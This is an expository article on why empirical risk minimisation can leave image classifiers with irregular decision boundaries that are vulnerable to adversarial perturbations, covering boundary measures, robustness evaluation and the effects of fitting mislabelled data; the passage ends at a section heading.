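# Irregular decision boundaries from empirical risk minimisation and adversarial vulnerability

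## Training error, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a machine-learning model, searches for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed set of labelled examples. ERM has produced image classifiers that make few mistakes on new photographs but fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the predicted class changes. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with a predicted class. One explanation for the failure is that ERM checks this division only at the training examples, so elsewhere the borders between regions may run too close to ordinary inputs, or bend and break up, without increasing the training error.

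### Classifiers, risk and the training objective

A classifier assigns a label to every input. Each input is a list of numbers. For example, a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 brightness values, which define a point in 784-dimensional space. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, most classifiers use a score function $s$ to turn the input $x$ into a real number, then take the sign of that number as the predicted class $f(x)$. With more classes, the score function returns one number per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For two classes and a continuous score, it lies where $s(x) = 0$. The steepness of a score function does not determine the position of its boundary, since doubling every score makes the function steeper but leaves the boundary in place.

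A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad a prediction is. The population risk is the average loss over the whole distribution $P$ from which inputs and labels come:

$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,\ell(s(X), Y).$$

This is the quantity one would like to minimise, but nobody knows $P$. What one has is a sample of $n$ training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and ERM minimises the average over those, the empirical risk:

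$$\hat{s} \in \arg\min_{s \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(s(x_i), y_i).$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the functions the model can represent, for instance all the functions a network of a given design can compute as its parameters vary. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) explicitly stated the limitation that the objective depends on the function's values at only $n$ points.

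The most natural loss is the error count, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Networks cannot be trained on it directly because they learn by gradient descent, which makes a small change to each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change almost never flips a prediction, so the error count has a slope of zero nearly everywhere. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth surrogate loss, then classify by thresholding the score at zero. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) extends this procedure to the adversarial setting. A common surrogate is the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y s(x)})$. For an example with label +1, a score of 5 has a loss of 0.007 and a score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.64, although both predictions are correct. A score of −0.1, which is an error, gives 0.74. Because the logistic loss never reaches zero, training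 can keep moving the boundary even after every training example is classified correctly.

No training method can eliminate some errors, because the input does not fully determine the label. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ has the label +1, the Bayes classifier predicts +1 when $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$ and −1 otherwise. No classifier has a lower error rate. If $\eta(x) = 0.9$ for a blurred picture, the Bayes classifier predicts +1 and is wrong one time in ten. A training set will contain some of these less probable labels, and careless annotators add more. Label noise refers to all training labels that differ from the most probable class of their input.

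A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Large networks can do this because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues list, among others, a network with a million parameters for 50,000 images and another with a hundred million for a million images. They also tested this directly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, by replacing 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the training labels with random ones and training an 18-layer network on each version by ERM. With half the labels replaced, the network ended with an error of 0.64 per cent on the corrupted labels, so it had memorised nearly all of them. Its error on correctly labelled test images was 18.8 per cent at its lowest during training and 44.6 per cent at the end, compared with 5.6 per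 cent for the same design trained on clean labels. ERM can therefore drive a network to fit noise, and this can raise its error on correctly labelled images. These error rates don't show what shape the boundary takes around a mislabelled point.

### Perturbations and adversarial risk

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, of size at most $r$, that makes the prediction wrong, so $\|\delta\| \le r$ and $f(x+\delta) \ne y$. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring size, and the choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. Suppose an image has four grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a perturbation brightens two of them by 0.03 and darkens the other two by 0.03. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.03. Its $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares, which is $\sqrt{4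 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. Changing only one pixel, by 0.06, gives the same $\ell_2$ norm but twice the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore allows faint changes everywhere, while an $\ell_2$ limit also allows a stronger change in a few places.

On real images the two limits differ much more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares undefended classifiers with entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended ones. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps) and, on a separate track, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. Neither norm tracks human vision closely, since shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can be invisible and still be a large change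 under both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats the norm as a threat model, a reproducible statement of what the adversary may do, and not as a full theory of visual similarity.

Adversarial risk is the probability that some perturbation of size at most $r$ makes the prediction wrong:

$$L_r(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big\{ \sup_{\|x' - X\| \le r} \mathbf{1}\{ f(x') \ne Y \} \Big\}.$$

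The supremum picks the worst input $x'$ within reach, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the classifier gets that input wrong. The label $Y$ stays fixed while the input moves, so the definition makes sense only for an $r$ too small to change the right answer. At $r = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate $L_0(f)$. For larger $r$, an input counts against the classifier in either of two cases: the prediction is already wrong, or it is right but a differently classified point lies within distance $r$. Hence

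$$L_r(f) = L_0(f) + P\{ f(X) = Y \text{ and } f(x') \ne f(X) \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } X \}.$$

The added term is where the boundary enters. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work with a close relative of it that ignores whether the original prediction was right. This is the boundary volume $B_r(f)$, the probability that a random input has a differently classified point within distance $r$. Writing $f^*$ for the Bayes classifier, they prove for two classes that

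$$\tfrac{1}{2}\{L_0(f) - L_0(f^*) + B_r(f)\} \;\le\; L_r(f) - L_0(f^*) \;\le\; L_0(f) - L_0(f^*) + B_r(f).$$

Up to a factor of two, a classifier's adversarial shortfall is its ordinary shortfall plus the probability that an input falls near its boundary. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because the true classes meet somewhere. Zhang, Peng and Yang show that for some distributions even a classifier chosen with full knowledge of $P$ has a shortfall that grows with $r$. An irregular boundary matters to the extent that it increases the shortfall beyond this unavoidable amount.

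### The 2013 report

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported and named adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weight until the prediction flipped. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in networks for photographs and handwritten digits. One small digit network made no errors on its training data and 1.64 per cent on test data. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, about 15 brightness steps out of 255) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise 1.7 times as large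 caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a linear classifier that got 6.7 per cent of its training data wrong, and so did not interpolate, was fooled by changes of about the same size, 0.062. They then trained networks on two halves of the data with no image in common. Perturbations computed against the network trained on one half, scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, produced a 43 per cent error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of equal size. They inferred that adversarial examples are not just a product of overfitting to one training set.

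### How robustness is measured

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, or one minus the adversarial risk. Computing it exactly would require searching the whole neighbourhood of each test input, in thousands of dimensions, which is infeasible for large networks. An attack searches only part of that neighbourhood. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the perturbation limit if necessary, and repeats. If the attack finds a misclassified point, the classifier is vulnerable at that input. If it finds none, such a point may still exist, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

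A verification algorithm uses the network's weights to compute a certified radius, a distance from the input within which the prediction provably stays the same. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Such algorithms usually rely on simplified bounds, so they may fail to certify inputs that are safe. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, an attack limited to a given distance causes it to misclassify 40 of them, and a verifier certifies 35 at the same distance. Robust accuracy on those images is then between 35 and 60 per cent.

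The gap between the two bounds has misled researchers. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-examined several published defences with an attack that compares the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points instead of using gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75 per cent to 0 for a denoising defence for large photographs, and from 75 per cent to below 10 for PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10. It stayed at roughly 47 per cent for a network with adversarial training, which fits the model to attacked images.

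Most of these overestimates come from gradient masking, which occurs when a classifier gives an attack no useful gradient to follow. For example, a defence might round every pixel to a coarse grid before the network receives it. Tiny changes to the image then leave the output constant, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stays where it started. The boundary may be as close as before, so a high score obtained this way is a measurement error and not evidence about geometry. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly by substituting smooth approximations for the steps that blocked the gradient, averaging over any randomness, and rewriting computations too deep to differentiate.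 They also listed symptoms of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random search succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, or an attack with no size limit still leaves some images correctly classified.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers were still quickly refuting most papers proposing defences. Evaluators have since moved towards AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks with no settings to tune. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had looked reliable lost much of their accuracy under it. Bunzel's figures come from this stricter test. Across 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, mean robust accuracy was 53.44 per cent, and the most robust model reached 75.28 per cent. On unaltered images, that model scored 93.6 per cent,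 compared with 99.5 per cent for the best undefended classifier. These robust accuracies are still upper bounds, though much more credible than those of 2018.

### The argument in four premises

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues briefly argue against relying on training error alone, because a large network can minimise the empirical risk by memorising the training data, and memorising leads to bad behaviour away from that data. The full argument for decision boundaries needs four premises.

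1. Fitting the training labels exactly produces an irregular decision boundary.
2. The networks that people train in practice have such boundaries.
3. This irregularity causes their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations.
4. Training with a different objective removes the irregularity, and the vulnerability with it.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others hold. For example, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that networks with more sharply curved boundaries are more vulnerable, but some other property of the network could produce both. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes vulnerability to networks being too linear, and on that account a perfectly flat boundary could be just as vulnerable. A new objective might also reduce vulnerability for reasons unrelated to exact fitting, in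 which case its success would be weak evidence that exact fitting was the cause.

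## What it means for a decision boundary to be irregular

All four premises depend on what counts as an irregular boundary, and researchers measure irregularity in at least five ways. The Lipschitz constant describes the score function, curvature and perimeter describe the shape of the boundary, and input margin and boundary volume describe how close the boundary comes to the data. A classifier can do badly on one measure and well on another, so applying a finding about curvature to boundary volume, for example, requires further argument.

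### Five measures

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a score function (written without the subscript that marks the risks $L_0$ and $L_r$) is the smallest number for which

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant of the score bounds how fast the score can change anywhere. The classifier itself has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps at the boundary, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

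The input margin of $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that receives another class:

$$m_f(x) = \inf\{\|x - z\| : f(z) \ne f(x)\}.$$

For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, $m_f(x)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) average it over the data distribution and call the result class stability, $\mathbb{E}[m_f(X)]$.

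Boundary curvature describes how sharply the boundary bends at a point. A plane that contains the perpendicular to the boundary at that point meets the boundary in a curve, and the curvature in that direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. An input space with hundreds of dimensions has many such directions, and a boundary may bend sharply in a few and stay straight in the rest. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, summarise the curvature of the whole boundary in one number. At each boundary point they find the largest ball that touches the point and lies wholly inside one region, then do the same for the region on the other side. The curvature of the whole boundary is one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere. It is zero for a flat boundary and $1/R$ for a set of well-separated spheres of radius $R$.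 It is also high when boundaries nearly touch, even if they are flat. If two parallel flat boundaries are 0.002 apart, no ball between them can have a radius above 0.001, so their curvature on this definition is 1,000.

Perimeter is the size of the boundary as a surface: its length in two dimensions and its area in three. One way to compute it is to thicken the boundary into a layer that extends a distance $\varepsilon$ on each side, divide the layer's volume by its thickness $2\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero.

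Boundary volume, $B_r(f)$, is, apart from ties, the probability that the input margin is at most $r$, so the two measures are closely linked:

$$B_r(f) = P\{m_f(X) \le r\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[m_f(X)] = \int_0^\infty \{1 - B_r(f)\}\,dr.$$

Class stability therefore summarises the boundary volumes at all radii in one average, which can hide a minority of inputs with very small margins. Suppose one classifier gives every input a margin of 0.09, while another gives a tenth of inputs a margin of 0.001 and the rest a margin of 0.1. Their class stabilities are almost equal (0.09 and 0.0901), but at $r = 0.02$ the first has a boundary volume of zero and the second has one of 10 per cent.

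### The slope of the score and the distance to the boundary

Multiplying a score by 1,000 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 1,000 but does not change the boundary, so the other four measures stay the same. A large Lipschitz constant is therefore not evidence of an irregular boundary. The constant is informative about the boundary only when compared with the size of the score.

The comparison gives a guarantee. Suppose $s(x) > 0$ and let $x'$ be any point in the other class, so that $s(x') \le 0$. Between $x$ and $x'$ the score falls by at least $s(x)$, and it cannot fall by more than $L$ times the distance:

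$$|s(x)| \le |s(x) - s(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This holds for every $x'$ in the other class, including the nearest, and the same steps work when $s(x)$ is negative. Hence

$$m_f(x) \ge \frac{|s(x)|}{L}.$$

Rescaling the score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the guaranteed distance does not change. For several classes and $\ell_2$ perturbations, Brau and colleagues bound this distance below by the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. If those scores are 5 and 3 and $L = 1$, no perturbation smaller than about 1.41 can change the prediction. The bound guarantees only stability, so a wrong prediction with a large gap also stays wrong under any perturbation smaller than the bound.

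The true margin can be much larger than the bound. For example, if $s(x) = x^3$ for inputs between −1 and 1, the boundary is at zero and the slope is steepest at the two ends, which gives $L = 3$. At $x = 0.5$ the score is 0.125, so the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.042, although the boundary is 0.5 away. The bound is loose because the score is flatter near the boundary than at the ends. It is exact when the score is the signed distance to the boundary, which is the input margin counted as positive on one side and negative on the other.

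The Lipschitz constant does little to restrict the boundary, because the signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 however jagged the boundary is. If two inputs are on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by no more than the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line joining them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to no more than the length of that line. (This requires the line to stay inside the input space, as it does for images with pixels between 0 and 1.) Almost any two-class classifier is therefore the sign of a score with Lipschitz constant 1, provided that points exactly on the boundary go to the positive class.

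Real networks can come close to this. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, built networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1. They trained one to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a curve with ever smaller triangular teeth, and it followed the teeth closely. Another reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, after they replaced the labels with random ones. A limit on the slope of the score therefore does not by itself stop a network from memorising noise. It does make the score small wherever the boundary is close, so the guaranteed distances are small there too.

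This affects an early explanation of adversarial examples. According to Brau and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of a network could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were large. Large bounds explain how a tiny change to an image can change the scores a lot. They are consistent with a decision boundary near the image but don't prove there is one, partly because multiplying the layers' bounds together usually overestimates $L$ and partly because the scores may also be large.

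### Shape and position

A flat boundary can run close to the data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, and the two classes meet at the vertical line $x_1 = 0.5$. The average input margin is 0.25, and 4 per cent of inputs lie within 0.02 of the line. If the inputs are instead spread evenly over the strip between $x_1 = 0.45$ and $x_1 = 0.55$, the boundary is the same line, with zero curvature and length 1, but the average margin drops to 0.025 and the share of inputs within 0.02 of the line rises to 40 per cent.

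Random noise will often fail to reveal such a boundary, so a classifier's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that its boundary is far away. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a flat boundary lies at distance $m$ from an input in $d$ dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be of order $\sqrt{d}\,m$ to cross it. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to any given surface, so moving along it brings the input only slightly closer to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough relative to the dimension and the distance to the boundary. An adversary who can choose any direction within a random subspace of 1 per cent of the dimensions needs a perturbation of only about $10m$.

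Conversely, a ragged boundary does no harm where there are no data. Suppose every input has $x_1$ below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the boundary is a jagged curve that stays between $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_1 = 0.6$. The curve can be arbitrarily long, with unbounded curvature at its corners, but every input is at least 0.1 away from it, so the boundary volume is zero for any $r$ below 0.1.

Weighting each piece of boundary by the density of the data there lets a perimeter account for this. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, study a quantity close to boundary volume divided by $r$. They prove that it converges to a weighted perimeter as $r$ shrinks, in a sense suited to minimisation problems. When the class densities are continuous, the weight is the density of the inputs, so boundary in nearly empty regions adds almost nothing.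 Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, use the same link for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. They define Gaussian surface area as the limit of $B_r(f)/(2r)$ as $r$ goes to zero. Boundary volume is therefore about $2r$ times the weighted perimeter for very small perturbations.

Flat pieces can also add up to a large boundary volume. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, consider a classifier that predicts the sign of the product of $k$ input coordinates. Its boundary consists of the $k$ flat surfaces where one of those coordinates is zero, so the input margin is the smallest of the $k$ coordinates in absolute value. With independent Gaussian coordinates, about 0.8 per cent of inputs lie within 0.01 of any given surface. With a hundred surfaces, the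 share within 0.01 of at least one is $1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100}$, or about 55 per cent. The surfaces meet at corners but none of them bends, so the vulnerability comes from their number. A standard method for learning a single flat boundary fits a polynomial and predicts its sign, and the method's accuracy guarantee does not rule out a fragile polynomial like this one.

### From boundary volume to adversarial risk

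Of the five measures, boundary volume is the most directly connected to adversarial risk. Zhang, Peng and Yang proved that a classifier's adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of its ordinary excess risk and its boundary volume, and at least half that sum. Both excess risks are measured relative to the Bayes classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs.

The theorem holds for every two-class classifier and every data distribution, and we can prove it one input at a time. Fix $x$, and let $\eta(x)$ again be the probability of the label +1. Let $\Delta = |\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, which measures how far the label is from a fair coin toss. The Bayes classifier errs at $x$ with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - \Delta$. If $f$ disagrees with it, $f$ errs with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. The ordinary excess at $x$, written $a$, is therefore 0 if the two agree and $2\Delta$ if they disagree.

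Suppose first that every point within $r$ of $x$ receives the same class. Then the adversary cannot change the prediction, so the adversarial excess at $x$ equals $a$. Since $x$ adds nothing to the boundary volume, both inequalities hold because $a/2 \le a \le a$.

Now suppose that both classes occur within $r$ of $x$. Whatever the label is, the adversary can reach a point where the prediction is wrong, so the error probability is 1 and the adversarial excess is $1 - (\tfrac{1}{2} - \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. This input adds 1 to the boundary volume before averaging. Since $a \le 2\Delta$, half the sum, $(a + 1)/2$, is at most $\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is the adversarial excess. Since $\Delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}$, the adversarial excess is at most 1, and so at most $a + 1$. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

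The factor of one half comes from inputs with uncertain labels. When both labels are equally likely, every classifier errs half the time without any attack, so an attack that makes the error certain raises the probability of error by only one half. If the labels are noiseless and the classifier makes no errors without an attack, the adversarial excess risk equals the boundary volume.

The exact formula for adversarial risk adds to the ordinary risk a term that *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) writes as $r$ times a kind of perimeter. This term counts only correctly classified inputs, so it depends on the labels. If a classifier gets every input wrong, the term is zero however irregular the boundary is, because an attack cannot make the result any worse. Boundary volume depends only on the classifier and the distribution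 of inputs, so it describes the boundary itself, but using it introduces a factor of two.

### A hundred small islands

A classifier can have almost no ordinary error and still have a large boundary volume. In this example, inputs are again spread evenly over the unit square, and the classes are noiseless and meet at $x_1 = 0.5$. The classifier predicts every label correctly except inside 100 islands, which are discs of radius 0.001. Their centres form a ten-by-ten grid with spacing 0.1, and the outermost centres are 0.05 from the edges of the square. No centre is closer than 0.05 to the line between the classes.

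The islands cover an area of $100 \times \pi \times 0.001^2 = 0.000314$, so they add about 0.03 per cent to the error rate. A test set of 10,000 inputs would contain about three of these errors. An adversary with $r = 0.02$ can also use every input within 0.02 of an island, and these inputs fill discs of radius 0.021. The discs do not overlap one another or the strip around the line, so their areas simply add:

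$$B_{0.02}(f) = \underbrace{0.04}_{\text{strip around the line}} + \underbrace{100 \times \pi \times 0.021^2}_{\text{discs around the islands}} \approx 0.04 + 0.139 = 0.179.$$

Boundary volume rises from 4 per cent to about 18 per cent. The theorem then implies that the adversarial excess risk is between 8.9 and 17.9 per cent. The exact value is 17.85 per cent, close to the top of the range because the labels are noiseless.

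Random perturbations rarely land in the islands. Lange and Vasilyan call the probability that random noise changes the prediction noise sensitivity. When each input is moved to a random point within 0.02, the islands change the prediction for only about 0.06 per cent of inputs, compared with 13.9 per cent when an adversary chooses the point. Lange and colleagues describe the same pattern in classifiers with deliberately planted backdoors, where the islands hold so little probability that they are hard to find, but many ordinary inputs lie a short step away from one.

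The table compares the island classifier with three others on the same square. The first is the straight split, the second is the same split with its score multiplied by 1,000, and the third has a saw-tooth boundary of length 10 that stays within 0.0005 of the line. The saw-tooth and island classifiers use the signed distance as their score.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Lipschitz constant | Average input margin | Curvature | Boundary length | Boundary volume at r = 0.02 |
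|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight split | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| Straight split, score × 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| Fine saw-tooth | 0.025% | 1 | 0.25 | unbounded | 10 | 4.1% |
| Hundred islands | 0.031% | 1 | 0.035 | 1,000 | 1.63 | 17.9% |

The saw-tooth boundary is longer than that of the islands and has higher curvature, but it is far less vulnerable. Its teeth are much finer than the perturbation, so the neighbourhoods of adjacent teeth overlap almost completely. Multiplying the saw-tooth's length by $2r$ would predict a boundary volume of 40 per cent, ten times the true value. For the islands, the same calculation gives 6.5 per cent, which is far too low because the neighbourhood of a small disc spreads outwards in all directions and is much larger than a strip of the same length. Perimeter predicts boundary volume only when $r$ is small compared with the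 details of the boundary. Curvature fails because it measures only the sharpest bend, not how often it occurs, so a single island would have the same curvature as a hundred.

The islands reduce class stability (the average margin) to about a seventh of its former value because the grid puts an island near almost every input. If all 100 islands were crowded into one corner of the square, with their discs still separate, the boundary volume would be the same but class stability would fall much less.

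An irregular boundary can be correct and still be vulnerable. So far the islands have been mistakes, but if the labels inside them truly belonged to the other class, the Bayes classifier would contain all 100 islands and have an adversarial risk of 17.9 per cent. A classifier that ignored them would have an ordinary error rate of 0.03 per cent and an adversarial risk of only about 4 per cent. Zhang, Peng and Yang use this choice to derive their lower bounds on the best achievable error rates. In their one-dimensional construction, the more probable class changes within an interval. A classifier can predict one class throughout and accept the errors, or predict both classes and leave a length of inputs proportional to $r$ open to attack.

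They also simulated the choice with 400 training examples and a single input variable, selecting among fitted classifiers either by ordinary validation error or by validation error under attack. As $r$ grew, boundary volume rose sharply under ordinary selection and stayed much higher than under adversarial selection. Adversarial selection reduced ordinary accuracy only modestly, and only at the larger radii.

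### Islands in higher dimensions

The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power $d$. If an island has radius $\rho$, an adversary can reach it from a ball of radius $\rho + r$. For evenly spread inputs, the ratio of exposed inputs to misclassified inputs is therefore

$$\left(\frac{\rho + r}{\rho}\right)^d.$$

With $\rho = 0.001$ and $r = 0.02$, the ratio is $21^d$, which is 441 in two dimensions, 9,261 in three and about 17 trillion in ten. The ratio can also be large when the island is larger than the perturbation. If the island's radius is ten times $r$, the ratio is 1.21 in two dimensions but nearly 14,000 in a hundred, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Ordinary test error therefore becomes a worse guide to boundary volume as the dimension grows.

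Even when the ratio is large, few inputs may be exposed. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.021 has a volume of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. Exposing 14 per cent of the cube would take around three thousand trillion islands, far more than any training set could produce at one island per mislabelled example. With evenly spread data and a realistic number of round islands, the exposed share is substantial only when $r$ is comparable to the distance between neighbouring training points. Lange and colleagues show a similar limit for Gaussian data. A classifier built from $m$ balls has a boundary volume of at most a constant times $mr$, whatever the dimension, so a few round islands cannot expose most inputs to a small perturbation.

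A thin misclassified band can expose many inputs while adding little to the error rate, even in high dimensions. A band 0.0003 wide that runs across the whole unit cube parallel to a face adds 0.03 per cent to the error rate in any number of dimensions. At $r = 0.02$ it exposes about 4 per cent of inputs, and four such bands, well apart from one another and from the true boundary, would expose 16 per cent. In high dimensions, the share of inputs that a given misclassified volume exposes therefore depends heavily on whether the volume forms compact balls or thin bands.

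## Fitting mislabelled examples exactly

The first premise, that exact fitting produces an irregular boundary, is best supported when some training labels are wrong. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and all similar photographs show cats. A classifier that interpolates the training data must predict "dog" for that photograph. If its test error is low, it predicts "cat" for most inputs nearby, so the decision boundary must pass between the photograph and those inputs. Interpolation does not determine the size or shape of the "dog" region. Shrinking the region lowers the test error but, as with the hundred small islands, may hardly reduce the adversarial risk.

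### Islands around nearest neighbours

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives every input the label of the closest training example. It fits the training set exactly, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. Each example's label applies throughout its cell, which is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other example. A mislabelled example among correctly labelled ones therefore turns its whole cell into an island of the wrong label.

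Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line of length 1, all of them truly belong to one class, and each training label is wrong with probability 1 per cent. The rule gives each new input the label of its nearest training example, so it errs on 1 per cent of new inputs however large the training set is. With 1,000 examples there are about 10 wrongly labelled islands with an average width of 0.001, and with 10,000 there are about 100 islands a tenth as wide. An adversary with $r = 0.01$ can succeed wherever a mislabelled example lies within 0.01 of the input. This holds for about 18 per cent of inputs with 1,000 examples and 86 per cent with 10,000, although the test error is the same.

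A majority vote among the five nearest examples nearly eliminates the islands. The vote is wrong only where at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens for about one input in 100,000. But its output differs from the given label on almost every mislabelled training example, so its training error is about 1 per cent. ERM would therefore select the rule with the islands, which has a lower training error.

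### Counting mislabelled neighbours

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions and for any interpolating classifier. Let $a$ be the noise rate, the probability that a training label is wrong, and suppose that it is the same for every input. Take a ball of radius $r/2$ that lies within one true class and contains a share $q$ of the probability. A training example falls in the ball and has a wrong label with probability $aq$. The probability that none of the $n$ examples does so is $(1-aq)^n$, so

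$$P\{\text{the ball contains a mislabelled training example}\} = 1-(1-aq)^n.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and $a = 1$ per cent, this probability is about 39 per cent for $q = 0.001$ and 99 per cent for $q = 0.01$. The smaller ball holds about 50 training examples, of which 0.5 are mislabelled on average.

Any two points in a ball of radius $r/2$ are at most $r$ apart. So if the ball contains a mislabelled training example and the classifier fits its training data exactly, every input in the ball is within $r$ of a point with the wrong prediction. This holds for any such classifier, whether it is a nearest-neighbour rule or a deep network.

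In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) extended this from one ball to many. They assumed that a finite set of balls covers much of the distribution, that each ball has at least a certain probability, and that none contains more than one true class. Given enough training examples, with high probability every ball contains a mislabelled one, which makes every input in the balls vulnerable. For example, suppose 100 balls with a probability of 0.01 each cover the whole distribution. With 1 per cent label noise, their bound requires about 76,000 examples for 95 per cent confidence that every ball contains a mislabelled one.

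### Narrow spikes and benign overfitting

A classifier can fit every wrong label and still avoid the 1 per cent test error of the nearest-neighbour rule. One way to build it is to change the best available classifier's predictions only at the mislabelled training points. The new classifier interpolates and has the same test error as the original, because a new input drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on one of those points. An adversary can still exploit those points, because the counting argument doesn't depend on the width of an island. On the line with 10,000 examples, the test error falls from the nearest-neighbour rule's 1 per cent to zero, but about 86 per cent of inputs stay vulnerable.

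This patched classifier is artificial, but smoother rules behave in much the same way. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, credit Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), among others, with interpolators whose ordinary error shrinks as fast as that of the best non-interpolating methods. These interpolators average the labels of nearby training examples, with weights that become infinite as the distance goes to zero. One such weight is

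$$K(u) = u^{-0.2}(1-u)^2,$$

where $u$ is the distance to a training example divided by the radius of the averaging window. At a training point, that example's own label has infinite weight, so the rule reproduces it exactly. A short distance away, the other labels take over. With twenty other examples spread evenly over the distances in the window, their weights add up to about 10. A single wrong label outweighs them only where $u^{-0.2}$ exceeds 10, which is within a hundred-thousandth of the window's radius.

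Benign overfitting means fitting noisy data exactly while keeping test error near its optimum. Spikes around mislabelled examples explain how this can happen, and also why the model may still be vulnerable to attack. Adversarial risk counts a spike of any width, although a real attack could easily miss a very narrow one. Stored images also have only 256 brightness levels, so a spike narrower than one brightness step contains no image except the mislabelled training image.

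### A theorem for every interpolator

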